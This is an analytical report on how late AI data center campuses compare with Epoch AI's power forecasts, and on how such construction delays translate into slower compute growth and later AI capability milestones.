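On November 4, 2025, Epoch AI published the months in which it expected five sites to reach 1 GW of facility power. The outcomes below combine Cleanview's date for New Carlisle with later Epoch AI figures, converted from IT power to facility power where necessary. The November figure for Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and the December figures also come from Epoch AI.

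| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Outcome | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 1–2 |
| xAI Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between June 11 and November 6 | 3–8 |
| Microsoft Fayetteville, now listed as Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | About 0.8 GW in December | More than 8 |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | About 0.8 GW in December | More than 6 |
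| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | About November 1 | 3 |

All five sites were late, and the median delay was between three and eight months. That is a long delay for forecasts that looked only three to nine months ahead and already used satellite images and permits.

Epoch AI gave single dates without ranges, so the dates can only be tested as P50s. If they were P50s and the sites were independent, the chance of all five being late would be 1 in 32, or 3%. But the sites share suppliers, and all five dates came from one forecaster's methods. With a pairwise correlation of 0.25, the five sites are equivalent to only 2.5 independent tests. A beta-binomial model, a standard way to describe correlated yes-or-no outcomes, raises the chance to about 13%. The record suggests that the dates were too early but doesn't prove it.

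Part of the error may have other explanations. Epoch AI picked sites that it expected to reach 1 GW within about a year, and a site is more likely to meet that test if its forecast date is too early. The Fayetteville result may also reflect a lower estimate of the site's size rather than slow construction. The forecast for Fairwater's first phase, published on the same day, was accurate, so the error may be larger for a campus's last buildings than for its first.

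Epoch AI's projections from June 11, 2026 provide a second test, over a shorter period. Epoch AI expected Denton to reach 250,000 H100e by June 30, and an earnings call and a satellite image from early July confirmed that it had. It expected Prometheus to reach 1 million H100e by October 1, but the site had only 770,000 in early December. New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta and Abilene now have about as much computing power as Epoch AI projected, but these figures need confirmation before the projections count as successes, for the same reason as the figure for Helios. Colossus 2 has 1,475,000 H100e, more than the 1.1 million projected for July 1, but it isn't clear when it passed that level.

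Until there are more results, a forecaster could use Epoch AI's dates as P50s for buildings that already have chillers, and add about three months to its dates for a whole campus reaching 1 GW. Three months is the low end of the range for the median delay in the 2025 forecast. The correction is cautious because the sample is equivalent to only two or three independent tests.

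## Carrying delays into forecasts of AI progress

If a campus opens six months late, AI progress may slip by less than six months, because the campus's user probably has other chips and can change how it uses them, and a rival may reach the same results anyway. The setback depends mostly on how much computing power is missing and whether other companies are short of it too.

### What a company loses when a site is late

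AI companies use chips to train new models, run experiments on how to improve them, and serve users. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that research will depend even more on chips as AI improves, because more computing power will also let companies run more AI systems as researchers.

Suppose a company plans to train a model for three months on 1 million H100e at a new campus, and the campus opens six months late. If the company waits, the model is also six months late. If it starts on time with 600,000 H100e at an existing site, the run takes five months and the model is only two months late. But the delay then also reduces the compute available for experiments and for serving users, because the chips at the existing site are being used for training.

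*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for research on more capable models and 19% for serving customers. If the company had 10% less computing power than planned, it could protect research by cutting the customers' share from 19% to 9% of the original total, or protect customers by cutting research from 64% to 54%.

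Cutting service is expensive when customers want more than the company can supply. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply. But each unit of computing power now serves more users. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. A forecast of service that counts only H100 equivalents would miss this gain.

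A company can also rent computing capacity. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a user of Colossus 1, which now belongs to Anthropic's rival SpaceXAI. Renting works only while someone has spare chips, and it doesn't increase the world's total capacity. A company can also split one training run among several campuses, but this is still uncommon, and developers have demonstrated it only at smaller scales than the largest runs.

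Better chips can make up for part of a delay. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. The average chip was therefore about 20% more powerful. A company whose building is late can fill it with the newer chips, unless it has already bought the old ones or the building can't power and cool the new ones.

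Better algorithms make up for less of a delay in computing capacity than their rate of improvement suggests. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that each year's algorithmic progress is equivalent to having 3.5 times as much computing power, with a 95% range from about 2 to 37. At 3.5 times a year, one month's improvement offsets a 10% shortage of chips. But most of that improvement would have happened without the shortage, so progress continues but remains behind schedule. A company recovers lost time only if the shortage pushes its researchers to find additional ways to save computing power.

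### How far the largest site falls behind

In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the largest AI data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. The estimate rests on only ten observations. When Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates to reflect their likely errors, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

The record for IT power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI, which is equivalent to growing 2.3 times a year. The gap suggests that each megawatt at a record site provides about 1.4 times as much computing power as a year earlier. A building that opens a year late with the latest chips could therefore have about 40% more computing power than if it had opened on time.

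When a record site slips and no other site takes its place, the shortfall is:

trend size / actual size = 2^(delay / doubling time)

With a six-month slip and a seven-month doubling time, the trend implies a largest site 2^(6/7), or about 1.8, times the size of the actual one at that date. If growth is between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, the ratio is between 1.5 and 2.3. Measured in power, which has a ten-month doubling time, the ratio is 1.5.

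Another site can limit the effect of a delay. If Colossus 2, with 1,475,000 H100e, had not opened, the largest site would be Abilene, with 1,019,000, only about 30% less.

The trend already includes past delays, because Epoch AI measures it from the dates when sites started running, not the dates companies promised. Extending the trend and then subtracting an average delay counts that delay twice. The factor of 1.8 applies to any delay beyond the average, or to a forecast built from promised dates.

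In June, Epoch AI expected that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that the record for largest site would return to trend around the end of that year. The table compares Epoch AI's projections for 2027 and 2028 with an extension of the 3.3-times trend. The December 2026 figure is Epoch AI's latest estimate.

| Date | Largest site | Computing power | Trend |
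|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million H100e | 1.5 million |
| October 1, 2027 | Google's Goodnight campus | 2.0 million | 4.0 million |
| November 15, 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | 4.6 million |
| January 1, 2028 | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million | 5.3 million |

Even Hyperion would be about 30% below the trend line, so "return to trend" is generous.

The lull may be shallower than the June projections imply, because Colossus 2 is already larger than assumed and is still growing. It had 946 MW of IT power in November, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 1,531 MW when SpaceXAI completes it in 2027. If the new part has as much computing power per megawatt as the existing part, the whole site will have about 2.4 million H100e, more than the Goodnight campus.

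Delays would again deepen the lull. Epoch AI's 2025 dates for whole campuses were at least three months too early at the median. If Cedar Rapids and Hyperion both slip by three months, the largest site in April 2028 will have about half the computing power that the trend implies. Four of the five largest planned sites on Epoch AI's November list are due in 2028. If one slips, another could take its place, unless the same shortage delays them all.

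### Why the world total may barely change

A company's largest site limits the biggest training run it can do in one place, but most computing power is at other sites. Buyers had about 20.2 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that total grew 2.6 times in 2026, the rate Li reports, it would end the year a little over 50 million. A delay to a campus of 1 million H100e, about the size of Abilene, would affect about 2% of that total.

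A missing share of computing power can be converted to time:

months behind = doubling time × log₂(1 / (1 − missing share))

If global AI computing capacity grows 2.6 times a year, it doubles about every 8.7 months. A late campus that leaves the total 2% short therefore delays growth by about eight days if its chips sit in a warehouse, and by less if the owner installs them elsewhere.

The same campus can be a much larger share of one company's computing power. For a company whose computing power doubles every seven months, the results are:

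| Missing share | Months behind |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 2.3 |
| 45% | 6.0 |

A six-month delay to a campus that would have supplied a fifth of a company's computing power sets the company back by a little over two months. Most of that gap closes when the campus opens, but the company has lost the experiments it would have run in the meantime.

Delays that affect many sites matter far more to the total. Suppose companies plan to increase the world's total from 50 million H100e to 130 million during 2027. If 60% of the planned 80 million opens on time, the total at the end of the year is 98 million, about three and a half months behind the plan. If a shared shortage lowers the on-time rate to 30%, the total is 74 million, about seven months behind.

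### Does each tenfold increase add a year?

The calculations so far assume that growth continues at its old pace after a delay. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth would slow because larger projects take longer. Its lead time estimates cover the period from planning a project to using the resulting model.

| Investment by one AI company | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
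| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's argument also assumes that investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because they don't know what it will earn. Instead, they pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting models to reach customers, and then decide whether to continue. Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, so each decision comes later.

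Epoch AI uses OpenAI as an example. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power, which was growing by about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

The simple rule of one extra year per tenfold increase would move the date only to about 2032, since going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 such increases. Epoch AI reaches 2035 by letting the delays accumulate, and much of the result depends on that choice. Epoch AI is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. It uses a year per tenfold increase in the article's main argument, but implies eight months in the closing discussion and acknowledges there that the true figure could be four.

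Several developments could prevent the slowdown, though Epoch AI expected that they would not be enough. Investors could use better benchmarks to judge what a model is worth before customers use it. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and they can save a lot of time by spending more, as Colossus 1 showed. A government program or automated construction could save more time.

The build-out since then shows little sign of the slowdown. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Growth was faster during a surge in 2023, but it hasn't kept declining as the lead-time argument predicts. Some projects are also moving faster than Epoch AI assumed. In 2025 it expected Meta's Hyperion to pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030. It now projects 1.632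 GW of IT power there in 2028, although that date could still slip.

Investors don't seem to have waited for returns either. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies can't keep increasing their spending indefinitely without outside money. But in August, Epoch AI concluded in a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

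It is too early for a strong test, so none of this refutes the argument. If each tenfold increase took an extra year, OpenAI's growth would fall from a factor of 2.2 a year to about 1.8. After 18 months, the two paths would be only 35% apart, which errors in the estimates could easily hide. Epoch AI also thought companies could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving those runs a larger share of the available chips. Companies may be running out of room to do this about now.

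### From slower compute growth to weaker models

Whitfill and colleagues modeled how a lasting slowdown would affect AI capabilities. They measure capability by *time horizon*, a metric from the research group METR. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to complete a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

Their model has two parts. First, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Second, algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and may get harder to improve as researchers use up the easy ideas. After a short adjustment, the growth rate of algorithms is a fixed multiple, *k*, of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of all research compute, then:

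growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + k) × growth of research compute

Here γ is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more training compute. The growth rates are logarithmic, so if the growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

The model's inputs are OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 and the company's projection of its spending to 2030. The model assumes that computing power per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute growth slows from about 2028.

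| Milestone | Delay compared with the old compute trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip more because a larger part of the way to them falls in the slow period.

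To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, which share nearly the same algorithms within each family. A single value of γ explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its training compute. But the gains flattened somewhat for the largest models, so a curve with diminishing returns fitted better. That curve produces the seven-year delay in the table's last row. With only two families of models, it isn't clear which version to trust, and the choice changes the delay for one-week tasks by five years.

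Late data centers fit this model only if they lower the growth rate of compute for years. If a milestone requires three more doublings of the time horizon, at seven months each, a six-month interruption in compute growth moves it from month 21 to at most month 27, but halving the growth rate moves it to month 42. A single late campus resembles the interruption, while a worsening shortage of electrical transformers would be more like the lower growth rate.

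The model's most doubtful assumption is that only compute limits research. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, since halving compute growth then lowers time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could change it more. The model rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips.

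That possibility is harder to dismiss than it was in 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The 2029 and 2033 dates are therefore probably both too late, and the gap between them is more useful than either date.

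Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to be able to replace all human researchers at an AI company in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, sites due in 2028 will open too late to affect that milestone. Delays in 2027 would still matter, because AI systems need chips to do research.

### One company late, or all of them

Forecasts of AI progress usually estimate when the first company will reach a milestone. Suppose companies A, B and C would reach one in months 12, 14 and 15. If a late campus delays only A by six months, B gets there first, and the milestone is reached two months late. If a shared shortage delays all three companies by six months, the milestone isn't reached until month 18, six months late. Companies also have fewer options in a shared shortage, because none of them has spare chips to rent out.

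Anthropic recently delayed training for reasons unrelated to construction. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes him calling this delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

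The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a much smaller effect on AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay, but suspects that the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small partly because only one company is late, and partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of work. A late data center could have a larger effect if it took chips away from experiments.

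The same group has estimated the effect of broader restrictions.

| Change | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay at Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
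| The same 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| Capabilities research capped at 15% of compute from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration as AI improves AI | About a year |

The estimates for the waits assume that the waits continue for as long as AI research is accelerating. All six figures come from one group's modeling and concern different milestones, so the table is only a rough guide to scale.

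A shared shortage of data centers resembles the cap more than the waits, because it leaves less computing power for research. According to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a cap slows progress immediately, while the benefits of a wait are more long-term. The one-year estimate for the cap agrees fairly well with the simpler conversion above. In Larsen and Dean's example, research's share of compute falls from 64% to 15%, a factor of 4.3, which equals about 15 months of growth at a seven-month doubling time. Construction delays would rarely cut research compute that much, since companies keep the chips they already have.

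Chinese competition would also limit how far a shortage confined to the United States could delay AI progress. Amodei writes that US companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a Chinese developer were nine months behind, a year's delay shared by every US company would postpone a milestone by only nine months. But China may not be able to keep pace on its own. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and only about 10% to China.
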